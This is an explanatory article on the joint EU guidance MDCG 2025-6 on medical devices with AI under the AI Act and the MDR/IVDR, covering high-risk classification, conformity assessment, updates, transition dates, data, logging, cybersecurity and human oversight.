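# MDCG 2025-6: the joint FAQ on the EU AI Act and medical devices

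## What is MDCG 2025-6, who wrote it, and does it bind anyone?

Under European Union law, software that looks for tumours on a CT scan is a medical device, because its maker intends it for diagnosis, and usually also an AI system, because it infers its output from the data it receives. The EU regulates the two separately, and a product that is both must satisfy both sets of rules. In June 2025 two groups of member-state representatives, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board), issued joint guidance on how the rules apply together. The guidance, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) ("the FAQ"), is also numbered AIB 2025-1 and answers 36 frequently asked questions. In its explainer *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), OpenRegulatory, a firm that advises device makers, describes the document as the first joint FAQ on medical device AI.

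### Two laws for one product

The device rules are in two regulations. Regulation (EU) 2017/745 (the MDR) covers medical devices in general, and Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (the IVDR) covers in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples taken from the body, such as blood. The MDR ranks devices by risk in classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and the IVDR ranks them in classes A to D.

Before selling a device, the manufacturer has to show that the device meets the law, through a procedure called conformity assessment. In the lowest classes the manufacturer can usually do this alone. From class IIa or class B upwards, and for certain lower-class devices such as sterile ones, an independent organisation called a notified body has to check the work. It audits the manufacturer's quality management system (written procedures for designing, making and monitoring products), reviews the technical documentation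 and carries out inspections. Most medical AI is in class IIa, class B or higher, according to the AI Board and the MDCG, so most of its manufacturers already deal with a notified body.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies across all sectors. The European AI Office, the Commission unit with a key role in carrying out the Act, presented the Act to the MDCG in October 2024. Its slides, *AI Office, AI Act and AI Board* (2024), divide AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are subject to the heaviest requirements, and the slides give transport, employment and border control as examples. Chatbots and similar systems are subject to specific transparency duties, while spam filters and video games count as minimal risk. A medical device with AI is generally high-risk if a notified body has to check it.

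The overlap between the laws is deliberate. EU product law follows a common template, the New Legislative Framework, under which several acts can cover one product and the product may go on sale only once it complies with all of them. MDCG 2025-6 cites the Commission's 2022 "Blue Guide" to product rules for this in a footnote. The AI Board and the MDCG reason that the MDR and IVDR deal with the risks of software but have no explicit rules for risks specific to AI. The AI Act adds those rules. It also covers fundamental rights, so a diagnostic tool that works worse for one ethnic group raises a question of discrimination as well as safety.

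The two bodies call the result "simultaneous and complementary" application. They give no general rule that the more specific law takes precedence where requirements overlap, although at least one online copy of the FAQ adds such a rule in its own summary.

### The two bodies and the drafting

Article 103 of the MDR established the MDCG, which has members from every member state, a Commission chair, and working groups that prepare guidance on particular subjects. Article 65 of the AI Act established the much newer AI Board. It first met on 10 September 2024 and is chaired by a member state. According to the European AI Office, the Board's job is to coordinate how member states apply the AI Act and to advise on AI policy.

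The MDCG originally planned to endorse the FAQ in the last quarter of 2024, according to Casus Consulting's tracker, *MDCG 2024 Planned Guidance Documents Progress Update*, which gives its status as "To be launched". In October, the AI Office told the MDCG that the AI Board was setting up a sub-group on the "interplay with MDR". The European Commission's *MDCG Subgroups / Working Groups, and their guidance and other documents* (2024) lists the FAQ, as of 6 December, among the tasks of the MDCG's New Technologies working group, which also handles guidance on device software and cybersecurity. Casus Consulting's *MDCG Working Group Q4 2024 Updates* (2024), a summary of the papers for the MDCG's December meeting, still lists the FAQ among new documents to develop, so most of the drafting probably took place in the first half of 2025.

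RAPS's *Euro Convergence* reports that Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer in the Commission's health department (DG SANTE), told a 2025 industry conference in Brussels that she expected a document of about 40 questions by the end of the summer, but stressed that the date could change. The department announced publication earlier than that, on 19 June, in the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) notice.

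A month before that, the text was still being edited. The trade association Pharma Deutschland hosts a tracked-changes draft of 16 May 2025, which has the same title as the final document, *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) & In vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation*. Officials in DG SANTE and in DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, commented in the margins. In some comments they pass on or answer a German proposal to simplify the answer on conformity assessment, and remarks from AESGP and FIDE, which represent the self-care and dental industries. Alkhayat marked five passages to be agreed at a meeting on 22 May. Two concern scope and classification, and the other three are in the section on transparency and human oversight, where several speakers at earlier discussions had complained of repetition. The draft's questions are numbered up to 47, but the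 editors were already merging or deleting some of them.

No known minutes record either body's endorsement, although the two adopted the document jointly. The best evidence of what they decided in the final weeks is therefore a comparison of the draft with the published text.

### What changed between May and June 2025

One change was to the document's central term. Earlier MDCG guidance used "medical device software", which means software with a medical purpose. That excludes accessories and the products in Annex XVI of the MDR, which have no medical purpose but can affect the body in similar ways. Casus Consulting gives coloured contact lenses and hair-removal lasers as examples. In a comment in the May draft, Alkhayat notes that an earlier meeting had raised this gap and that a newer term, Medical Device Artificial Intelligence (MDAI), was meant to be broader. The editors therefore replaced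 "medical device software" with "MDAI" in the question on high-risk status. They also proposed a note saying that MDAI covers accessories, in vitro diagnostic devices and Annex XVI products.

The published FAQ keeps that note and adds a row for Annex XVI products to its classification table. The definition is still a little awkward, since MDAI means AI systems "used for medical purposes" but includes products that by definition have no medical purpose. Because of the note, the FAQ's answers about MDAI also apply to a hair-removal laser with AI in it.

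A second change concerned the legal meaning of "substantial modification", the AI Act's term for a change to a system that requires a new conformity assessment. Device makers wanted to know whether it means the same as a change that requires one under the MDR or IVDR. The draft cited a recital of the AI Act (part of the explanatory preamble) that treats "significant change" and "substantial modification" as equivalent in substance, and concluded that manufacturers should evaluate such modifications under the existing device framework. Tatjana Evas of DG CNECT commented on this answer, "Its not correct, propose to delete". The published version omits both the citation and the conclusion. It describes substantial modification as "an autonomous concept under the AIA" (the AI Act) and refers readers to future Commission guidelines, but someone will still have to assess how those apply to devices.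 A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that an update that is minor under the MDR is also minor under the AI Act.

The editors also had to choose between two questions about software that a hospital builds for its own use. The first was whether "high-risk AI systems" of this kind need a CE mark, the label that shows conformity with EU product law, and the answer explained that they do not meet the condition for being high-risk. The second was whether such software is high-risk, and the answer was no. The published FAQ has the second question and a matching row in the classification table. It also has a note, absent from the draft, in which the two bodies undertake to provide further guidance because of the "inherent possible risks" of such software. They seem to have been uneasy about the result of the legal test.

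The FAQ omits some material from the draft. In the draft, custom-made devices were not high-risk unless they belonged to class III and needed a third-party assessment. The FAQ has no question on these devices, so their makers have to use the general test. It also omits the draft's decision tree for classifying software, leaving only the table.

A smaller edit recurs throughout the text. Where the draft applied AI Act duties to "MDAI", the published version often has "high-risk MDAI", as in the duty to design a system so that its operation is sufficiently transparent. The narrower wording is accurate because that duty applies only to high-risk systems. The change probably matters more than it looks, since a reader of the May draft could have concluded that all medical AI had to meet the duty.

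### Structure and terms

The published FAQ has seven parts.

| Part | Questions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I. Scope of application and classification | 1–4 | When the AI Act applies to medical software, and when that software is high-risk |
| II. Requirements | 5–22 | Quality and risk management, data, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity |
| III. Clinical/performance evaluation and testing | 23–26 | Evidence that a device works, including studies with patients |
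| IV. Conformity assessment | 27–28 | Which procedure a manufacturer has to follow |
| V. Substantial modification/significant change | 29–31 | Updates, and devices already on the market |
| VI. Post-market monitoring | 32–34 | Tracking performance after sale |
| VII. Other questions | 35–36 | Software that hospitals make for themselves, and training for the people who use medical AI |

Part II contains half of the questions, and eight of those deal with transparency and human oversight, even after the cuts in May. Many of the answers there begin with an outline of what the MDR and IVDR already require, then cover what the AI Act adds.

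The device regulations place their main duties on the "manufacturer", and the AI Act on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The introduction to MDCG 2025-6 tells readers to treat every reference to a manufacturer as a reference to a provider. For a typical device company, this means the same legal entity is responsible for complying with both the device regulations and the AI Act. It also makes the paperwork easier to combine, and the FAQ strongly encourages manufacturers to include their AI Act documentation in the files they already keep under the MDR or IVDR.

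MDCG 2025-6 concludes that "deployer" in the AI Act cannot be understood as referring to "user" in the device regulations. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A user is any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device. If a hospital buys a program for reading X-rays, the hospital is the deployer and the radiologist who works with the program is a user. A patient who runs a diagnostic app at home is also a user, but there is no deployer unless a clinic or some other organisation uses the app under its own authority.

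MDCG 2025-6 does not keep to this everywhere. Its answer to question 15 attributes to the MDR and IVDR a "foundational principle" that information for deployers must be clear, but the same answer describes the duty in those regulations as one towards users. Manufacturers should probably write instructions for use with both audiences in mind, whichever word an answer uses.

### Legal standing

The FAQ, AIB and MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) & In vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation* (2025), states in a disclaimer on its first page that it "is not a European Commission document", that it cannot be regarded as the Commission's official position, and that its views are "not legally binding". Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret EU law with binding effect. A company therefore does not break the law merely by departing from the FAQ,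 but it has no guarantee that a court will agree with the answers if it follows them.

Formally, the FAQ expresses what representatives of the member states have endorsed, and the Commission remains free to take another view. The introduction makes the guidance "without prejudice" to anything the Commission may adopt under the AI Act. The FAQ is easy to mistake for the Commission's own view because Commission officials edited the draft, the Commission chairs the MDCG, and the FAQ is on the Commission's website. Al-Faruque (2025), in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act*, attributed it to "The European Commission's Medical Device Working Group". The Commission may yet take a different view, since by June 2026 it had drafted guidelines on which products count as high-risk, including medical devices with AI components, as reported by Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission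 drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

Manufacturers and notified bodies nevertheless have good reasons to follow the FAQ. The European Commission's *Guidance* page describes MDCG documents as "a common understanding" of how to apply the device regulations in practice. The member states that share this understanding also run the authorities that supervise devices and designate notified bodies. A manufacturer that reads the law differently would probably have to defend its reading to people who follow the FAQ.

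There was also little other guidance in mid-2025. At the Brussels conference, RAPS reports, Sarah Mathew of the notified body BSI said there was not yet much guidance on how the AI Act would work, and Marco Caproni of TÜV SÜD, another notified body, said the lack of AI standards posed significant risks for industry. Ninu, writing for the certification company DQS in *EU regulators release joint guidance on AI-enabled medical devices*, encouraged companies to review the FAQ thoroughly and align their practices with the changing rules.

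The two bodies introduced the FAQ as "a first set of answers" that they would continuously develop and update, but no update has appeared so far. The MDCG puts a revision number on guidance it reissues, and in March 2026 the European Commission's list still showed the June 2025 text without one. On 12 August 2026, OpenRegulatory still marked that text as "Current". The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, had by then been in force for just over two weeks, and the FAQ still describes the Act as it stood before the amendments.

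## When is a medical device with AI high-risk, and how is it assessed?

Most of the FAQ's answers matter to a manufacturer only if its AI system is high-risk. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to (Article 6(1)) or because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications (Article 6(2)). Medical devices with AI usually become high-risk under Article 6(1).

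### The two-part test

To be high-risk under the AI Act, software must first be an AI system, meaning that it infers its output from its input. A program that calculates a risk score with a simple fixed formula probably falls outside that definition, in which case only the MDR or IVDR applies.

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is itself a medical device, or it is a safety component of one.
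- The MDR or IVDR requires a notified body to assess the device.

The AI Board and the MDCG use a table to apply the test to each device class. In every row, the answer on the notified body matches the answer on high-risk status, so one column covers both here.

| Device | Notified body needed, and high-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes |
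| MDR class IIa, IIb and III | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI products | Yes, except non-invasive ones in class I |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes |
| IVDR class B, C and D | Yes |
| In-house devices under Article 5(5) | No |

Under the MDR, a notified body assesses only the sterility aspects of a sterile class I device. If such a device contains AI that counts as a safety component, the AI becomes high-risk because the device has to be sterile, even though sterility may have nothing to do with the software.

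A device's class determines its status under the AI Act, but a high-risk label does not change the class, for example from IIa to IIb. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take the same view, because the AI Act "builds on the sectoral risk classification of regulated products". An ordinary class I device therefore stays outside Article 6(1) however sophisticated its model is. If the EU moved a group of devices down to class I, they would leave Article 6(1) without any amendment to the AI Act.

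The Act's bans on certain practices apply to devices of every class, including those with a "No" in the table. So do the transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people they are dealing with a chatbot. A class I device can also be high-risk under Article 6(2) if its use is on the Annex III list, since the table covers only Article 6(1).

### Which AI features the narrower "safety component" may release

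In a footnote, the AI Board and the MDCG quote the original definition of a safety component, which covers a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps both criteria but narrows the first, so that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. A new Article 6(1a) adds that a system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), however, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, whatever its purpose.

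The change does not affect software that is itself a medical device. A stand-alone program that looks for fractures meets the first condition without being a component of anything, so its high-risk status does not change. Features inside a larger device may no longer be high-risk if they have no medical function. Examples might be AI that powers down a CT scanner between patients or predicts how long appointments will take. The European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, describes these features as functions that only assist users or optimise performance, provided that their failure poses no health or safety risk.

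Under that proviso, most AI features in medical devices probably still count as safety components. The European Commission counts false negatives, false positives, delays and gradual loss of performance as failures. In one of its examples, a household gas appliance, AI that makes combustion more efficient is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, while AI that only adjusts the heating schedule is not. By the same reasoning, AI that cleans up a scan to shorten the examination is meant to improve efficiency, but it would still be a safety component because it could also smooth away a small tumour.

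The European Commission does not appear to have finalised its guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. Comments were open until 23 July, with formal adoption to follow, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The draft predates the Omnibus and quotes the old definition, although its explanation of a safety function nearly matches the wording that legislators later adopted. The guidelines will not be binding even when final. The draft's examples come mostly from lifts, vehicles, farm equipment and household appliances, so for now a device maker has to argue by analogy from those products.

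### One procedure for both laws

A high-risk device goes through the conformity assessment that the MDR or IVDR prescribes for its class, and the AI Act adds no separate procedure. During that assessment, the notified body also checks the AI Act's product requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which include data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

Article 43(3) of the AI Act also applies parts of the Act's Annex VII, which give the notified body specific powers over AI. The notified body can ask for access to the manufacturer's training, validation and testing data. If it is not satisfied with the manufacturer's tests, it carries out its own. It can demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the manufacturer has to retrain the system before applying again.

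The FAQ lists the relevant parts as points 4.3, 4.4, 4.5 and one paragraph of 4.6, but the Omnibus has since added point 3, on assessing the quality management system, and point 5, on auditing it afterwards. The European Parliament and Council call this a technical correction. They also confirm that a manufacturer may build the AI Act's quality management elements into the system it already has under the device rules. The extra work is probably modest for a company that a notified body already audits.

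Notified bodies can issue a certificate after reading only a sample of a manufacturer's files. They examine at least one representative device in each category for class IIa and class B, and at least one in each generic device group for class IIb and class C. MDCG 2025-6 confirms that these sampling rules also apply to devices that are high-risk under the AI Act. A company with several class IIa programs in one category could therefore get its certificate before anyone outside the company has read the AI documentation for all of them.

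The notified body must be entitled to assess AI. Under the amended Article 43(3), a body designated under the MDR or IVDR may do so if the authorities have checked that it meets certain AI Act criteria, including independence and expertise. It must also apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the Omnibus's entry into force. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives that date as 27 July 2026 on its page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), so the deadline falls in late January 2028.

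Some devices are also on the Annex III list. The FAQ's example is an emergency triage system, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care. Under Annex III alone, the provider could assess the system without a notified body. If the system is also a medical device that meets the Article 6(1) test, the AI Board and the MDCG say that the Annex I route applies, so the provider has to go through the MDR procedure with a notified body. They say that a system that only sorts people by biometric characteristics and has no medical purpose has to comply with the AI Act alone.

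The Omnibus has since added a narrower version of this rule to Article 43(3). According to the FAQ, Annex I "alone should prevail", whereas the amended article determines only which conformity assessment the provider must follow. The difference could affect timing, because a triage device falls under both Annex III, for which the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027, and Annex I, for which they start on 2 August 2028. A cautious provider would plan for the earlier date.

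### Software that a hospital builds for itself

Article 5(5) of the MDR and of the IVDR exempts in-house devices from most of the device rules, including the check by a notified body, if the health institution meets certain conditions, such as not transferring the device to another legal entity. Since no notified body is involved, in-house software does not meet the second condition of Article 6(1) of the AI Act, so the FAQ does not treat it as high-risk.

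This result does not depend on how dangerous the software is. A hospital's own stroke-detection program could do as much harm as a commercial one. If the hospital passed it on to another hospital that is a separate legal entity, the exemption would no longer apply and the program would probably become high-risk.

Some AI Act duties still apply. The FAQ names only the prohibited practices but makes clear that there are others. Article 50 applies where its conditions are met, and Article 4 requires the hospital to support AI literacy among its staff. The FAQ's answer may be too broad, because it considers only Article 6(1). A triage tool that a hospital writes for its own emergency department is still a use listed in Annex III, and the FAQ gives no reason why Article 6(2) would not apply to it.

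The two bodies promised further guidance on in-house software but gave no date, and there is no confirmed sign of it so far. Neither the Omnibus nor the Annex I chapter of the Commission's draft guidelines deals with these devices.

### Updates after sale

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which it was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current deployer.

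Under Article 25, a customer such as a hospital takes on the duties of a provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk program. Retraining a purchased program on the hospital's own scans might count as such a modification. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

It must also issue the guidelines on substantial modification that the FAQ refers to, but the Act sets no deadline for them. The AI Office was still developing them in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE. Until they are published, manufacturers have only the definition to work with.

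Predetermined changes are the main way to avoid repeated assessments. In the technical documentation, the manufacturer describes how the system may change and how each change will be validated, and the notified body checks this plan at the first conformity assessment. Later changes within the plan are not substantial modifications. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a model every six months on new images, and to release the retrained model only if it misses no more tumours than the previous version.

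It is less clear whether the exemption for planned changes covers only systems that keep learning after sale. Article 43(4) mentions only those systems, and the FAQ's answer begins with them. Many medical AI programs do not learn in use. Instead, the manufacturer retrains the model and sends out an update. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification in a way that excludes any change planned in the initial assessment, however the system learns, so planned updates to a fixed model probably do not count as substantial modifications either. The Omnibus did not alter either provision.

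The AI Board and the MDCG also reason that, because a predetermined change is not a substantial modification, it "should not be understood as a change to the certified medical device" under section 4.10 of Annex IX to the MDR. This does not follow, because section 4.10 requires the notified body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use, and has no exception for changes the manufacturer planned in advance. A rule in the AI Act about substantial modification cannot create that exception, particularly as the FAQ's previous answer treats the concept as belonging to the AI Act alone.

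A better argument for the same conclusion is that if the notified body approved the plan as part of the device, a change within the plan arguably does not alter the approved device. But this depends on what the notified body approved under the MDR, so a manufacturer would do well to have that assessment expressly cover the plan.

Section 4.10 is also in a chapter of Annex IX that applies mainly to class III devices and some class IIb implants. Makers of class IIa software have a different duty, which the FAQ does not discuss. Section 2.4 requires them to tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to their quality management system or range of devices. More detailed EU guidance may follow, since the AI Board and the MDCG expected to draw on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which was drafting guidance on such plans in 2025.

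### When the rules start: a chest X-ray program

Question 31 of the FAQ covers devices already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply. The FAQ gives that date as 2 August 2027, but the Omnibus has moved it to 2 August 2028 and has also changed part of the answer.

Take an invented class IIa program that flags possible pneumonia on chest X-rays. The company sells the first copy in March 2027.

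| Event | The FAQ's answer (start date 2 August 2027) | The amended AI Act (start date 2 August 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells a copy before the start date | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |
| It sells an identical copy after the start date | High-risk duties apply | No high-risk duties, because it sold the first copy in time |
| It makes a significant design change before the start date | No high-risk duties yet | No high-risk duties yet |
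| It makes a significant design change after the start date | High-risk duties apply | High-risk duties apply |

The answers differ in the second row. The AI Board and the MDCG relied on the Blue Guide, under which "placing on the market" refers to each individual product, not to a type of product. On that reading, a copy of the program that a hospital bought in July 2027 would fall outside the high-risk rules, but a copy bought in September would fall under them. The company would have needed an AI Act assessment to keep selling the unchanged software.

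That reading no longer holds for the transition. Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, the grace period applies to the "type and model" of an AI system. A company that lawfully sold at least one copy before the start date may keep selling identical copies without further certification under the AI Act. The amended Article 111(2) does not contain those words, and a recital is not binding in the way an article is. But the recital addresses this point directly and is consistent with the article, so a court would probably follow it.

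The Omnibus also changes the date in Article 111(2). The article used to refer to significant design changes from 2 August 2026, a year before the rules for medical devices were due to start, so the FAQ assumed by analogy that the later date applied to devices. The amended article refers directly to the date on which the high-risk rules begin to apply.

The company could benefit from releasing a redesign shortly before the rules start to apply. If it releases a new version in June 2028, the first copy of that version also predates the rules, so the version should get its own grace period. Changing the design after 2 August 2028 is riskier. Under one sentence of the recital, the grace period lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", while under another only a "significant change" ends it. The old program has also never had an AI Act assessment, so the company may have no approved plan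 of predetermined changes to rely on. Even routine retraining could put the grace period in doubt.

For high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, the grace period ends even without a redesign, and providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. The FAQ does not mention this rule, and the Act does not define "public authorities", so it is uncertain whether public hospitals count. If they do, a company that sells its X-ray program to them would have to make even an unchanged version comply by that date.

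## What does the AI Act add to a device maker's existing duties?

A manufacturer with an MDR certificate already has a quality management system, a risk file and a plan for monitoring its product after sale. Article 8(2) of the AI Act lets the manufacturer add the AI Act's tests, reports and documents to those files and procedures, but this does not reduce the amount of work. The article also makes the provider responsible for full compliance with every applicable law, and MDCG 2025-6 repeats that condition straight after encouraging integration. If the AI Act requires a check for bias that the MDR does not, the manufacturer still has to do it, even if the result goes into the existing risk file.

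The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows two relevant additions. The Commission must publish guidelines on integration by 1 August 2027, but these could not remove any duties. The rules it must adopt by 2 August 2027 could, because a new Article 2(13) allows it to limit specific AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equal or better protection.

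| Subject | What the MDR and IVDR already require | What the AI Act adds for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system | Written procedures, in proportion to the device's risk class and type | At least thirteen listed aspects, including data management |
| Risk management | Continuous work to reduce risks to health and safety | Risks to fundamental rights |
| Data | Reliable clinical data for evaluating the device | Rules on the data used to develop the model |
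| Technical file | Software design, architecture and evidence of conformity | Datasets, key design choices and computing resources |
| Traceability | A unique identifier that follows the device through the supply chain | Automatic logs of how the system operates |
| Cybersecurity | Protection against unauthorised access | Defences against attacks on the training data and the model |
| After sale | Surveillance and incident reports | Interaction with other AI systems, and reports from deployers |

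Article 11(2) of the AI Act requires device makers to draw up a single technical file covering both the Act and the applicable medical device regulation. The rules on how notified bodies sample these files do not change.

### Quality and risk management

Device makers will already be familiar with much of what the AI Act requires of a quality system, such as a strategy for regulatory compliance and procedures for testing. The main addition is a set of procedures for data, from acquisition and labelling to storage and deletion. The Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies meet some of the quality system requirements in a simplified way, an option the original Act gave only to the smallest firms.

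The AI Act changes risk management more. MDCG 2025-6 implies that all three regulations aim to protect fundamental rights, but its footnote for this cites only Article 9 of the AI Act. If a program misses 5% of pneumonia cases overall and 9% in one ethnic group, the manufacturer has to weigh the missed cases against the program's benefits under the MDR. Under the AI Act, it also has to consider whether the difference is discriminatory, even if patients in that group are still better off with the program than without it.

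According to the FAQ, validation must include verifying that the device does not infringe fundamental rights. The FAQ does not describe a test for this or specify how large a difference between groups would be too large. Article 9 is no more precise, requiring only that the remaining risk be "acceptable".

### Data: the X-ray program

Device law treats data mainly as evidence about the finished product. Article 10 of the AI Act also covers the data from which the model learned, and the Act distinguishes three uses:

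- **Training data** set the model's learnable parameters.
- **Validation data** are for evaluating the trained model and tuning the settings it does not learn by itself. They can be part of the training set.
- **Testing data** are for an independent evaluation before the system goes on sale.

The FAQ uses "validation" in both its device-law and AI Act senses without distinguishing them, so the word is easy to misread. In device law, it means showing that the product works as intended, which is closer to what the AI Act calls testing.

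Suppose the company with the pneumonia program redesigns it in 2029, which triggers the high-risk duties. It has 100,000 chest X-rays from five hospitals. It might train the model on 70,000 of them, use 15,000 to choose the score at which the program raises a flag, and keep 15,000 for the final test. If a patient's X-rays are in both the training and test sets, the test is not independent. The company should divide the images by patient, and preferably test on a hospital whose images it did not use in training.

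Next, the company has to check whether its images represent the patients and hospitals for which it intends the program. The characteristics that the FAQ lists include age, sex, ethnicity, location, medical condition, the environment of use and the measurement inputs. If all five hospitals use modern fixed scanners, the program may do worse on images from a portable machine at the bedside. The company could collect such images or exclude portable machines from the intended purpose. Under Article 42(1), which the FAQ does not mention, a system trained and tested on data that reflect its setting of use is presumed to meet the Act's rule on settings.

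Checking for bias between ethnic groups may require data on patients' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The FAQ refers to an exception in Article 10(5) that allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data. The Omnibus has moved the exception to Article 4a and extended it to deployers, so a hospital could also use it to check the program on its own patients. The exception applies only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. Whoever uses the sensitive data must delete them once the bias has been corrected and may not give other parties access to them, so a hospital could not rely on this exception to send its patients' ethnicity data to the company.

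The FAQ calls for data that are "sufficiently representative" and a sample "of adequate size", but does not specify how many images are enough. It leaves further detail, including how to separate the datasets, to Commission guidelines. Guidance on applying these rules to medical devices is to follow those guidelines. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are also working on standards for data and bias, which matter because a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity.

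The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, gives late standards and guidance as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules in its recitals. The amended Act sets no date for the data guidelines. It requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and their product law together, but these are supposed to build on the harmonised standards for each law, so they will probably take longer. For now, the company has to set its own criteria for the data and be ready to defend them to the notified body.

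### Instructions, logs and cybersecurity

The device regulations already require clear information on a product's purpose, operation and limitations. Article 13 of the AI Act also requires the design to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of patients. A hospital could see, for example, that a pneumonia program is less reliable for children.

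The FAQ goes further than Article 13 of the AI Act on explainability. It calls explainability a binding obligation and says manufacturers must ensure that deployers can understand the "logic" of the AI, whereas Article 13 requires information on a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Taken literally, the FAQ's wording might exclude a neural network with millions of parameters, because it has no logic that a radiologist could follow step by step. Under Article 13, it is probably enough that the radiologist knows what a score means and when not to rely on it.

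Patients get less from the AI Act's transparency rules than the FAQ implies. The FAQ says these rules reinforce the need to inform "affected persons", but Article 13 is about information for deployers. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it would not normally help a patient whose X-ray an AI device misread.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, a period the FAQ does not mention. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. For the X-ray program, a useful log would probably include the software version, the time, a reference to the image, the score and whether the program raised a flag. The company could use these records to investigate a missed case or notice that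 the scores had shifted after an update.

The AI Board and the MDCG also expect logs to help reveal bias. The log just described could not do this because it contains nothing about the patient. Someone would have to link its entries to age, sex or ethnicity, and to a later confirmed diagnosis, which creates a data protection problem. If the program runs on the hospital's servers, the hospital may also control the logs, so the company would do well to agree on access before the sale.

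The AI Act adds a cybersecurity duty to protect against attacks that work through the model. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data, for instance by labelling X-rays that show pneumonia as healthy. Model poisoning targets a pre-trained component that the manufacturer builds into its system. Article 15 also covers inputs altered to make the model err, though the FAQ does not discuss these. The Omnibus amended the AI Act so that products under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, count as meeting Article 15 if they meet that law's conditions. Device makers cannot use this provision because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

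### When a surgeon should not be able to intervene

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state". With the X-ray program, the radiologist can look at the image and disagree. The difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which Article 14 mentions but the FAQ does not. A radiologist who studies the flagged images and skims the rest is formally in control but will not catch many of the program's misses.

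The FAQ uses a surgical robot as an example. The AI Board and the MDCG say in answer 18 that systems should allow human intervention in critical decisions. They say in answer 19 that the design of a highly autonomous surgical system "should not allow human intervention in critical parts" of an operation, "whereby leaving the patient at risk".

They reconcile the two by treating human oversight as a risk management measure. Device law ranks such measures: safe design comes first, then protective measures such as alarms, then safety information for users. On this view, an override is useful only so far as it makes the patient safer. If a robot is halfway through stitching an artery, a surgeon who stops it at once may cause a bleed. A safer design might finish the stitch or clamp the vessel, then stop and hand over to the surgeon. Article 14 allows this because it requires a halt in a safe state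 and oversight in proportion to the risks.

The principle is sensible, but it gives designers little guidance. Locking the surgeon out prevents mistaken interventions, but it also stops the surgeon from correcting the robot's errors. The manufacturer has to compare the harm from each. The harm from uncorrected robot errors is probably harder to estimate, since failures at critical moments should be rare. The FAQ says only that the manufacturer must include such considerations in its risk assessment. It does not define a critical part of an operation, limit how long a lockout may last or address robot failure during one.

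The sentence is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody may intervene during critical parts, or that the design should block only interventions that would put the patient at risk. The second, narrower reading fits the AI Act better, because Article 14 includes the ability to override the output "in any particular situation", subject to proportionality. Risk management cannot entirely replace Article 14. A manufacturer might calculate that a robot is safest if nobody can ever interrupt it, but it would still be selling a system that people cannot effectively oversee.

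### Clinical evidence and real-world testing

The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. It does not use the terms "clinical evaluation" or "performance evaluation". The MDR and IVDR require evidence that the device is safe, performs as intended and, where applicable, benefits patients.

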